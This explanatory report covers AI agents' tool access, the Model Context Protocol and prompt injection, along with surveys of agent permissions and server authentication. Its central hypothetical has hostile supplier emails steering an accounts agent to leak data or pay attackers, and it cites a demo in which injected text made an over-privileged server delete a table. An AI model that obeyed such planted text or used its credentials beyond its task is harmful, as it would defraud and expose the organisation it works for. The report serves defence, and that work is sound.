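# AI agents with direct access to sensitive systems, and the limits of prompt-injection defence

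## How a language model is connected to tools, and what prompt injection is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. Some of the text the model produces is a request, such as to search a mailbox or change a record. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, defines agents as "hybrid software systems" that combine a model with traditional software. It divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Many useful agents have both kinds, and the information they collect often includes text that strangers wrote.

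An imaginary mid-sized company uses an AI accounts assistant that reads emails from suppliers, looks up the invoices they mention and pays the ones that are due. The program around the model holds three credentials for this work. The first is a login to the accounts mailbox that allows it to read and send email. The second is a read-only login to the invoice database, which also stores every supplier's bank details. The third is an access token that allows transfers from the company's current account through the bank's payment API (an interface through which one program asks another for data or actions).

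### One tool call from start to finish

A supplier emails to ask why invoice 4417 is still unpaid. The program sends the model this email and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that specifies its arguments and their types. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that these definitions go into the system message, the block of text where a developer puts standing instructions. The model therefore receives the tool list as text, and developers pay for it as input.

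The model then outputs a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments in a structured format called JSON. Here, those are the name of the lookup function and the number 4417. This output does not itself query the invoice database; Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The program reads the call and runs the matching code with the stored database login. The model receives only the schema and the result, not the function's code, so the login can stay out of its context (all the text it has to work from at that moment). This is sensible, but the protection is limited because the model can still cause the program to use the login.

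The result contains an amount, a due date and a supplier name. The program appends it to the context and calls the model again. The model may then output a second tool call, to the payment function. This loop continues until the model's output contains no tool call.

The application's own code handles the step between the model's output and the execution of a tool call. According to *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, a course text from Aalto University, the application has to parse the arguments, validate them and decide whether the call is valid at all. An application can also skip all of this and execute whatever the model outputs. A few tools don't depend on the application's code to run them. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

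Developers also choose how much the model gets to specify. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the code already knows. In its example, a refund function takes no parameters because the code already has the order number. OpenAI recommends this to make calls more reliable, but it also matters for security. If the assistant's payment function takes only an invoice number, and ordinary code looks up the bank account, the model cannot specify a different account.

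### Why the same request can produce different calls

For each next token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A passage from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, excerpted in jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), describes this step, "sampling", as the obvious reason why the same question gets different answers. Tool calls also consist of tokens, so they are sampled in the same way. If, after the supplier's email, the model gives a probability of 98% to the token that begins an invoice lookup and 2% to the token that begins a payment, about one run in fifty will start with a payment.

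Developers can try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls it, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, the output of hosted models varies. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), attributes this to server load. Providers process requests in batches, and the results change with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other customers are active. Some providers have also removed the option to change the temperature. Anthropic returns an error if a developer sets it to anything but the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

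Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much tool calls vary when a model repeats the same task. He gave six models 19 office-type tasks (contact lookups, scheduling, sums, chains of several tools) and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tool names scored 0.87 on average and the arguments 0.69. Arguments scored 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for well-specified ones. Variation in the choice of tools predicted failure, but variation in the arguments did not. This is reassuring for a search query, which works under several phrasings, but less so for a payment, where the arguments are the amount and the destination. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran at a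 temperature of 1.0, so the figures may well overstate or understate the consistency of newer models, though these still use sampling.

Conventional business software rests on a different assumption. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write an ordinary processing step as

$$s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$$

where the current state $s_k$ and the input $x_k$ together fix the next state. A step that runs through a language model gives no such guarantee. Mandl and colleagues point out that the variation may have no immediate effect while the output remains a proposal. Once the output selects a tool, a different choice can modify resources outside the system.

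The bank's payment API, at the other end of this chain, is conventional. It moves the money if the token is genuine, the token's permissions cover transfers and the request has the right format. It has no information about why the request was made. This was reasonable when the caller was a program a developer had written, because anyone who read the code could see when it would call the bank. An agent has the same permissions, but when it calls the bank depends on whatever text is in its context.

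Randomness is only part of the problem, and probably the smaller part for security. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, and it follows the instructions in a supplier's email once, it will follow them every time it is given that input.

### From function calling to the Model Context Protocol

OpenAI introduced function calling to its developer interface in June 2023. It had trained the models to recognise when a function was needed and to output matching arguments. OpenAI's announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), suggested uses such as sending emails and turning questions into database queries. It also warned that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown that untrusted data in a tool's output "can instruct the model to perform unintended actions". OpenAI told developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action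 with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

In these early systems, developers wrote a separate connector for every combination of application and data source. In late 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard meant to make this unnecessary. The release included ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, the Postgres database and others (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). In July 2026 MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

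MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application, here the accounts assistant. A server is a program that wraps an outside system and offers its functions as tools, so the assistant would have one server for the mailbox, one for the invoice database and one for the bank. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so the assistant would have three clients. Each client sends a "tools/list" message to get a list of its server's tools and a "tools/call" message to use one.

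The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the current specification, makes the host responsible for consent and security policy, and states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. Although the servers are isolated, the host puts the results from all of them into the context of a single model. Text from a mailbox server can therefore influence a call to a bank server, even though the two servers never exchange a message.

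The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how clients and servers communicate, including the message format, the transport and the way a server describes its tools. Its documentation states that the protocol "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs", which leaves approval before a call to the application. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter on tool calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, but in technical standards "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The chapter adds that the protocol mandates no particular form of user interaction, though it does require servers to validate their inputs and implement access controls. Since the July 2026 release, a server can also use a new, simpler mechanism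 to interrupt a call and ask the user for confirmation, if its developer chose to include this.

Two open-source chat applications can use the same protocol to connect to the same servers, yet they handle a model's tool requests very differently. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, read the code of both. NextChat sends the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it. ChatMCP opens a dialog box that the user can close only by allowing or cancelling the call.

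### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker writes into the model's input, for example by typing into a company's chatbot or by getting a passage added to a user's otherwise harmless request. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, a document or an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate. The indirect form is the main concern for the accounts assistant, because anyone who knows the mailbox's address can write to it.

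Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to say something its vendor has forbidden. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the whole subject because they don't see a vendor's embarrassment as their problem. But the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user or the company that deployed the agent.

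The attack works because the developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the employee's request and the supplier's email all end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can label the email as data, but the labels are also tokens, and whether they have the intended effect depends on the model's training. Nothing in the mechanism stops a sentence in the email from having the same effect as a sentence from the developer.

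Willison took the name from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the visitor's input separately, so the database engine treats the input only as a value. If a visitor types SQL into a name field, the database stores it as a name instead of running it.

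A language model has no placeholder of this kind. David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent cure. He describes filters, special training and markings around untrusted text as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not make it. Arguing from how current models work, he concludes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was, though he does not present this as a proof.

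The strict format of tool calls does not restore the boundary either. A schema can guarantee that a payment call contains an amount and an account number with the right number of digits, but an attacker's account number also meets those requirements.

Some attacks contain no instructions. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection" as a separate category and give attacker-supplied values for financial parameters as an example. Ordinary invoice fraud, such as a forged invoice with the wrong bank details, belongs in this category. A detector that looks for suspicious commands would miss the invoice because it contains none.

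### What one email could ask for

The accounts assistant is in the position of what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The supplier has no right to transfer money from the company's account, but could try to get the assistant to do it by sending instructions in an email, because the assistant has that right and reads the supplier's mail.

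| Credential | Intended use | What a hostile email could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, read and send | Answer suppliers' questions | Forward other people's correspondence to an outside address |
| Invoice database, read-only | Check what the company owes | Reply with other suppliers' invoices and bank details |
| Payment token | Pay invoices that are due | Pay an invented invoice, or send a genuine payment to a different account |

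Whether the model would comply with a given email depends on the model and the defences around it, and has to be tested. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison recommends planning as if an attacker who gets tokens into the context has complete control of what follows, including tool calls. David C likewise says an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to the same tools.

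Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for one kind of damage, data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The assistant meets all three conditions because it can access the invoice database, reads incoming mail and can reply. Removing any one of them prevents the theft in principle, but the third is hard to remove completely because any tool that can load a web address can also send information out. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, which can create this combination without anyone planning it.

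Unauthorised payments require only hostile text coming in and a payment tool, so an assistant that cannot send email could still pay the wrong person.

The usual first response is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task requires. MCP has some support for this, since a server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. The assistant doesn't need to delete emails or edit suppliers' bank details, so its credentials should not allow either. But it does need the payment token, because its job is to pay invoices. If the bank offers the option, the company can still restrict the token to accounts already on file and a fixed sum per day. The bank's software would then apply these limits to every transfer, regardless of what the email contained or how the model interpreted it.

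## What public code and server scans show about agent permissions

The company with the accounts assistant can look up what its agent is allowed to do, but outsiders usually can't, because such settings are private. Much of the software that connects agents to tools is public, however. Developers publish MCP servers on code-sharing sites, and thousands of running servers answer requests from anywhere on the internet. In 2026 several groups of researchers counted what they found in the code, documentation and replies of live servers. Their figures therefore describe what agents could do and provide very little evidence of what agents did.

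### What the tools can do

The largest count, in Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein compiled it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, using servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The accounts assistant's invoice lookup would be a perception tool and its payment function an action tool. To check the sorting, Stein had 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates label samples, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

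Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage, which Stein measures by downloads from NPM and PyPI, the public registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python packages. Each time a developer installs a server, for example to let a coding agent control a browser, Stein counts the download towards every tool on that server, whether or not an agent ever calls it. Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. They leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in commercial chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies run every day.

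The rise still looks real. It is larger among servers from registered companies, such as payment firms and software vendors (21% to 71%), so hobby projects don't explain it. Stein also applied each older server's October 2025 tool list to all earlier months. A server that began by reading data and later gained tools for changing it therefore counts as acting from the start, which if anything makes the rise look smaller. Of published tools, 51% read and 36% act, but the servers developers install most are the ones that act.

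Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser, control a computer or run any code it writes. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that act. The general-purpose label is less reliable than the other label, because six human checkers agreed with the model on only 72% of servers. Permission rules are easier to write for narrow tools than for general-purpose ones. For example, the accounts assistant's payment function could refuse any sum above a limit. But if the assistant also had a browser logged in to the bank's website, it could make a transfer above the limit there, and the payment function's rule would not apply. Stein similarly notes that a browser tool can download a necessary file or malware.

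The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment servers roughly kept pace. Many of the new ones deal in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken or fraudulent transfer is harder to reverse. Stein also estimated how much is at stake in the work each tool supports, using a US survey that asks employees how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer administration. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than the overall pattern predicts. The measure is crude because it rates the occupation rather than the tool. In medicine, for instance, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. Software work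 accounts for 67% of public tools and 90% of server downloads, so an agent that edits code is more representative than one that pays invoices.

Counting individual tools also misses what they can do together. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that 370 of 1,360 servers (27.2%) had tools that could be part of a chain that leaks private data, though each tool may be harmless by itself.

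### Whether an application stops to ask

The host application can require a person to approve the model's request before acting on it, and Majeed and colleagues measured how many applications do this. They searched GitHub with 46 queries, discarded projects with fewer than ten stars (a rough sign of interest from other users), and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to separate real applications from servers, software kits and documentation. GPT-5 correctly classified 65 of the 68 projects they had labelled by hand. The final set had 1,723 open-source applications.

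To decide what counted as a control, the authors first read 50 of these applications themselves. They settled on three definitions:

- **Approval** means that the code clearly contains a step that blocks a tool call until the user responds.
- **An allowed list** is a setting with which the user switches servers or tools on or off in advance, and which the program checks when it runs.
- **Logging** means that the application, in its normal configuration, keeps a record of at least some connections, tool calls or errors.

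Two authors labelled 29 of the 50 independently and reached 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled the full set. For the questions about human control, it received the files that contained the most relevant keywords and could answer "Unsure". It gave that answer for at least one label in 529 applications, and the authors resolved 471 of those by hand. In a final check of 30 random applications, 96.5% of the labels were correct.

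Of the applications, 90.8% kept a log and 77.2% had an allowed list, but only 37.2% had an approval step. The most common combination, at 40.0%, was a log and an allowed list with no approval step. If the accounts assistant worked this way, an employee would switch on the bank server once, the model could then make payments without anyone's approval, and the log would record each payment after the money had left. One application in five had neither an allowed list nor an approval step, so the model could use every connected tool from the start.

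The 37.2% is a share of projects, so an obscure application counts as much as a popular one. The sample also includes programs in which an approval dialog would make little sense. About 69% are assistants for end users, but 22% are tools for developers who build or test AI systems, and the rest is infrastructure that often has no user to give approval. The model analysed only selected files, so it may have missed approval steps elsewhere in the code. This suggests that the share among assistants is somewhat higher. However, an application with an approval step doesn't necessarily prompt the user every time. One in the sample stops prompting for a tool once the user chooses to always allow it. The code also doesn't show whether people read the prompts they get.

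A server can also ask for confirmation, but not all servers do so reliably. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that some of the servers it examined have destructive tools that "fail open", meaning that the action goes ahead when the check is unavailable.

Allowed lists also have a weakness, because they assume that a server stays the same after the user switches it on. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the entire public MCP registry, the official list through which developers distribute servers, as it stood in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server kept its name but its address moved to a different host, and the protocol does not notify installed clients of the move. Most of these changes are probably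 ordinary maintenance. But the registry does not record tool definitions, so users can't check there whether a server that could previously only read data can now delete it.

### Who can call a server

An approval dialog protects only the calls that pass through the host. A remote server has its own internet address, and anyone who finds it can send a tool call directly, without a language model or prompt injection, unless the server requires authentication, or proof of who is calling. The first version of MCP did not require authentication. A March 2025 revision adopted OAuth, the standard behind "log in with" buttons on websites. With OAuth, the user logs in and the service gives the application a token with limited rights. The simpler alternative is a static key, a fixed string that someone copies into the application's settings. Anyone who has the key can use it.

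In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet devices and services instead of web pages. They sent the opening message of an MCP session to each of the 28,715 candidates they found and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% used static keys and 30.45% used OAuth. Two researchers reviewed 100 of the servers by hand and found one false positive, so the count of servers is probably sound.

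In a random selection of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold anything sensitive. One was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Both findings affect how to interpret the 40.55% figure. The typical open server is an experiment, but the protocol gives an outsider no way to tell which servers hold real data without looking inside.

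Servers that use OAuth have flaws too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. In 96.6% of them, the server checked too little before registering a new client program. The sample was far from random. The researchers could automate their tests only on servers that support automatic registration, so registration flaws were likely to dominate. They also had to exclude 316 servers that they couldn't access because of strict company controls, and those may well be better defended.

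*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes servers that check the login properly once, then reuse the authorisation for later tool calls without checking who is making them. Such a server is a confused deputy even if the model makes no mistakes. The paper's analysis of public code, with tests on the researchers' own machines, found this flaw to be widespread, in mature projects as well as new ones.

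*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an audit by an independent security researcher, reports a much higher figure. Padilla gathered candidates from eleven sources, including package libraries, MCP directories and public records of website certificates, and scanned them four times in July 2026. He confirmed 640 live servers and ran security tests on 414, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

Servers without OAuth can still authenticate callers, for example with a static key. Padilla draws this distinction in his results, but in his discussion section he calls the 91.8% without OAuth "unauthenticated". That word better fits a figure from his third scan, in which 106 of 464 live servers (about 23%) let anyone call a tool without a credential.

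Padilla's selection of servers also raises the 91.8% figure. He excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, and his ethics section says he tested only servers that required no authentication (which is hard to reconcile with the static keys he reports finding). A server with working OAuth normally rejects unauthenticated requests, so it had little chance of being among the 414.

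Kraishan estimated exposure from source code and got the lowest figure. A scanner searched the code of 14,353 registry servers for patterns that suggest a weakness and flagged 9.57% for opening a network connection without authentication. Kraishan then checked a sample of the findings by hand and found that only 56% were real across all types of weakness. Of the 42 sampled findings of unauthenticated exposure, 30 were real, which lowers the estimate to about 6.8%. Only 7 of 42 were real for command injection, where outside input ends up in a system command. Raw matches from a code scan are therefore weak evidence without a check of this kind.

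| Study | Servers counted | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers from internet search engines | Does it lack any authentication? | 40.55% |
| Padilla, third scan | 464 live servers from eleven sources | Can anyone call a tool without a credential? | About 23% |
| Padilla, tested servers | 414 live servers, mostly ones that let strangers in | Does it lack OAuth? | 91.8% |
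| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers with public code | Does the code seem to open an unauthenticated connection? | 9.57%, or about 6.8% after correction |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Among the servers Zhou and colleagues studied, 69.55% lack OAuth, counting both those with static keys and those with no authentication. Padilla's selection of servers probably explains much of the remaining gap to 91.8%. Kraishan's figure is low partly because the registry includes many servers that run on the user's own computer and never open a network connection. The two available estimates of the share of live remote servers that accept calls from anyone are 23% and 41%. They come from different sources and different months, and there is no strong reason to prefer either.

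On the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands without authentication, which would let a stranger take over the machine. He identified the tools from their names, descriptions and parameters, so some may not work as advertised. One server can list several such tools, so the number of affected machines is smaller. This is still the most worrying figure in the audit, because an attacker could use such a tool without having to trick a model.

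### What the stored credentials permit

Authentication controls who can reach a server, but the damage a call can do depends on the credential the server holds for the system behind it. The accounts assistant's login to the invoice database is read-only, so no call can change an invoice.

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, checked whether public database servers recommend logins of this kind. They picked out the 272 servers that work with SQL databases from 10,862 records in two existing collections, and could retrieve the code of 254. For each of these, they compared the access that the setup instructions tell the user to grant with the operations in the code. They sorted both into reading, writing and administration (creating or deleting whole tables, for instance), and recorded an excess if the instructions asked for a higher level than the code used.

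Of the 254 projects, 207 (81.5%) had excess permissions. Forty-seven explicitly called for the database's most powerful account or for all privileges, and in 31 of those the code only read and added records. One project recommended an administrator account although its code only read three tables of background information. Forty-six projects (18.1%) had working credentials written directly into their code, not counting placeholders and examples that could not log in anywhere. These credentials included 252 passwords. Anyone who reads the public code can copy such a password and, if the database is reachable from outside, log in without going through the MCP server or its agent.

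Database permissions can block a harmful request whatever the model does, but excess privilege removes that safeguard. Like the bank's payment API, a database checks permissions, not the reason for a request. Ma and colleagues built a demonstration with a reporting server that should only have read data but held an administrator's login. Hostile text in the model's context led the server to delete a table of user details, and the database recorded a normal operation by an authorised account. A read-only login would have blocked the deletion. Sharing accounts makes this worse. If a reporting server and a maintenance server use the same login, the database cannot distinguish them, and both get rights that only one needs.

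The 81.5% figure describes instructions, though, and a careful administrator can ignore them and supply an account with fewer permissions. It may also overstate the excess in the projects themselves, because some may need more access than is apparent from their code. Many database servers have a general query tool that passes on whatever SQL the model writes, and the comparison could not cover operations that are determined only when the program runs. Only 123 of the 254 could be made to run. The rest failed mostly because of incomplete code, missing components or a need for outside systems, so a company would struggle to deploy about half of this sample as published. The hardcoded passwords are firmer evidence because they are visible in the code.

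Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for carrying out a particular kind of task, show similar excess. In *SkillScope* (2026), a study of skills that ask for or do more than their task requires, a third of the confirmed cases (2,211 skills) were general tools and another quarter were productivity tools. Most of the excess was in the plain-language instructions, so a scanner that reads only program code would miss it, as would a company that reviews the code but skims the text.

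### Private systems, valuable data and actual abuse

None of these scans covers the deployments that matter most to a bank or a hospital. Stein's census leaves out tools that companies build for internal use, and Majeed and colleagues studied only open-source applications. Internet search engines do not index servers behind a company firewall. Servers that run on a user's own computer cannot be seen from the network either, and Padilla thinks these local servers may be the majority. The findings may not hold for private systems. Zhou and colleagues could not get into 316 servers, which may mean that companies protect their remote servers better than hobbyists do. But a firewall does not reduce the permissions of a database login, and an internal agent may hold far more powerful credentials than a public demonstration because its builders trust the network around it.

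A scan also reveals little about how valuable an exposed tool is. An open server that returns the weather and one that returns customer records count the same in a percentage. Researchers could tell them apart by calling the tools and reading the results, but that would mean looking at strangers' data, so they mostly just confirm that they can get access. The best indirect evidence is how quickly the servers disappear. Of the 464 that Padilla found in his third scan, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, which is typical of experiments and temporary test systems. Of the 41 he had rated as critical, only nine were gone. Padilla concludes that the most dangerous servers are also the most persistent, perhaps because people depend on them for real work. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only 41 servers and a single three-day interval.

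The scans could not have detected whether anyone has abused these permissions. Stein's download figures measure installations, not tool calls. Padilla checked each of his 68 vulnerability reports by hand before filing it, but he confirmed them with his own harmless probes. The table deleted in the experiment by Ma and colleagues belonged to the researchers. Finding out whether an attacker ever used an open server or a login with excessive permissions requires the operator's logs or a report from the victim, and a server with no authentication may not have recorded who called it.

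## Why builders give models direct access, and which safeguards they report

Code can show how much access an agent has, but not why someone chose to give it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 teams that build agents, from start-ups to global companies, and an online survey of builders with 306 valid responses, both carried out between April and November 2025. The main results cover the 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on fewer than 30 answers.

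Of the 66 respondents who gave their reasons for building an agent, 80% named higher productivity and 72% fewer hours of human work, while only 12% named lower risk. Interviewed teams said that even agents that take minutes to respond were about ten times faster than a member of staff. The reasons for connecting agents directly to company systems are less explicit, and some are more convincing than others.

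### Access to data and the right to act

An agent saves little clerical time if someone has to copy the data into it by hand. In the survey, 89.7% of deployed systems took information from databases and 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data. At most 29 people answered this question, so 69% is about 20 systems. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 83%. Still, the finding fits the work that the interviewed teams described. For example, one agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, which it could hardly do without medical records.

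The case for letting an agent change things is weaker. Six of the 20 interviewed teams give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's online services, writes a bug report and proposes a plan for human engineers to carry out. Most of the time saved presumably comes from the investigation. The accounts assistant could likewise match emails to invoices and prepare a list of payments for an employee to release in the bank's own software. The company would lose a few minutes a day, but the assistant would no longer need a payment token.

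Research agents tend to have fewer restraints than deployed ones. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys 100 papers on agents that do computer-security work and finds that 95% of the systems support fully autonomous operation and only 13% include any human review. Research prototypes usually have no customers to harm, so this is weak evidence about companies. Among the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, while research prototypes run for longer. An agent therefore doesn't seem to need full autonomy to be useful. But ten steps are more than enough to look up an invoice and pay it, so a step limit by itself does little for security.

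### Cheap connectors and borrowed credentials

Ready-made connectors have made it easy to give agents broad access. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and found that 20 support MCP. A ready-made server comes with whatever functions its author thought useful to anyone, so a programmer can connect it without deciding which functions to include, as they would have to when writing a connector by hand.

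This probably explains some of the excess access in off-the-shelf products, though the evidence is indirect. It explains less about the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, because 17 of the 20 wrote their own agent software. Some did so because they had to fit it to proprietary systems or because company policy prohibited certain outside libraries.

A connector also needs a login, and it is quickest to use an existing one. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents for a project hosted by the security company Adversa AI. They describe agents as running under the operator's own identity or a broad service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey report commissioned by the company Strata, plausibly attributes this habit to the age of most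 identity systems, which date from a time when the users were people, not programs that run continuously and call APIs on their own.

Estimates of how often agents share credentials differ widely. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% of organisations require a separate identity for each agent and enforce the rule. Another 32.2% have the rule but apply it inconsistently, and only 3% acknowledge that their agents share or inherit credentials. According to AInauten's *The agent security gap*, a second-hand summary of a June 2026 survey of 107 enterprises by the technology news site VentureBeat, about a third gave every agent its own limited identity, and most agents shared credentials. SecureWorld's 3% is surely too low as an estimate of sharing, because some of the organisations that apply the rule inconsistently must also have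 agents that share credentials.

One of the interviewed teams deliberately gives its agent the user's permissions, so that the agent can open only what the user can open. The team finds this hard to maintain because it can fail when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. A user's permissions also cover a whole job, so they can allow more than a single task needs. If a clerk who may pay any supplier asks an agent to check one due date, the agent is also permitted to pay any supplier while it checks.

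### What narrow limits cost

Someone has to work out which permissions a task needs, and for some agents these change from minute to minute. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes a coding agent that a user asks in one session to summarise a file, write code, run it and query company data. Fixed permissions wide enough for the last two tasks are far too wide for the first. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that older systems, with their security and compliance requirements, had limited what their agent could do or where they could deploy it. Each approval also takes up some of the time that the agent was meant to save.

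There is also evidence against the objection that limits make an agent worse at its job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for specialised agents, one of which includes airline bookings. Ordinary program code could enforce 74% of the benchmarks' written rules, such as a ban on cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken, and 95% of the enforceable rules needed only a simple check, usually of the tool call itself. When the researchers ran the agents with and without such checks, the checks eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. This is probably because a refused call gives the model feedback, so it can try something permitted instead of finishing with a wrong result.

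Hong and colleagues measured completed tasks, but not the hours engineers spend writing rules or the time agents spend waiting for approval. Their agents also had a fixed set of tools. The burden of safeguards is therefore a poor excuse for omitting them from an agent like the accounts assistant, which has few tools and follows rules the company has already written down. It is a better excuse for a general-purpose agent with a browser and a command line, because nobody can list in advance everything the agent may legitimately need to do.

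### Safeguards left to the customer

Another reason, supported most clearly by product documentation, is that many vendors supply the access and leave buyers to set the limits. Companies build their own agents on platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms generally offer guardrails (rules or filters that restrain the agent) as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 business platforms in the Index describe ways to set up guardrails but no sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage it can do.

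HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing, is one of the Index's detailed examples. A business that builds an agent on HubSpot's Breeze platform can choose whether the agent's actions need approval, which they do by default. An agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use of the agent, and the model isn't open to inspection by the customer.

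AI developers describe a similar division of work. Under the heading "Let users decide" in *Prompt injections*, OpenAI writes that it explains the risks when a user connects ChatGPT to another app, and that organisations can control which features are available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, assigns work on prompt injection to model developers, and sandboxing and least privilege to the companies that deploy agents. This division is partly sensible, because OpenAI cannot know which suppliers a company pays or how large a normal invoice is, so the company has to set limits on payments itself.

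The arrangement fails when the customer doesn't know about its share of the work. Neelou and colleagues conclude that the controls that would contain an agent tend to be off by default, optional or available only for an extra fee. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), Neelou added that coding agents and agents that operate a computer usually enter a company through individual employees, bypassing its procurement checks. Those employees may never open the settings, and the security team may not know the settings exist.

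### What the products document

The Index also shows that even a careful buyer can find out little about these products' safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing, or isolation in a virtual machine, for nine of the 30 products. Nine had no documented guardrails. They found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

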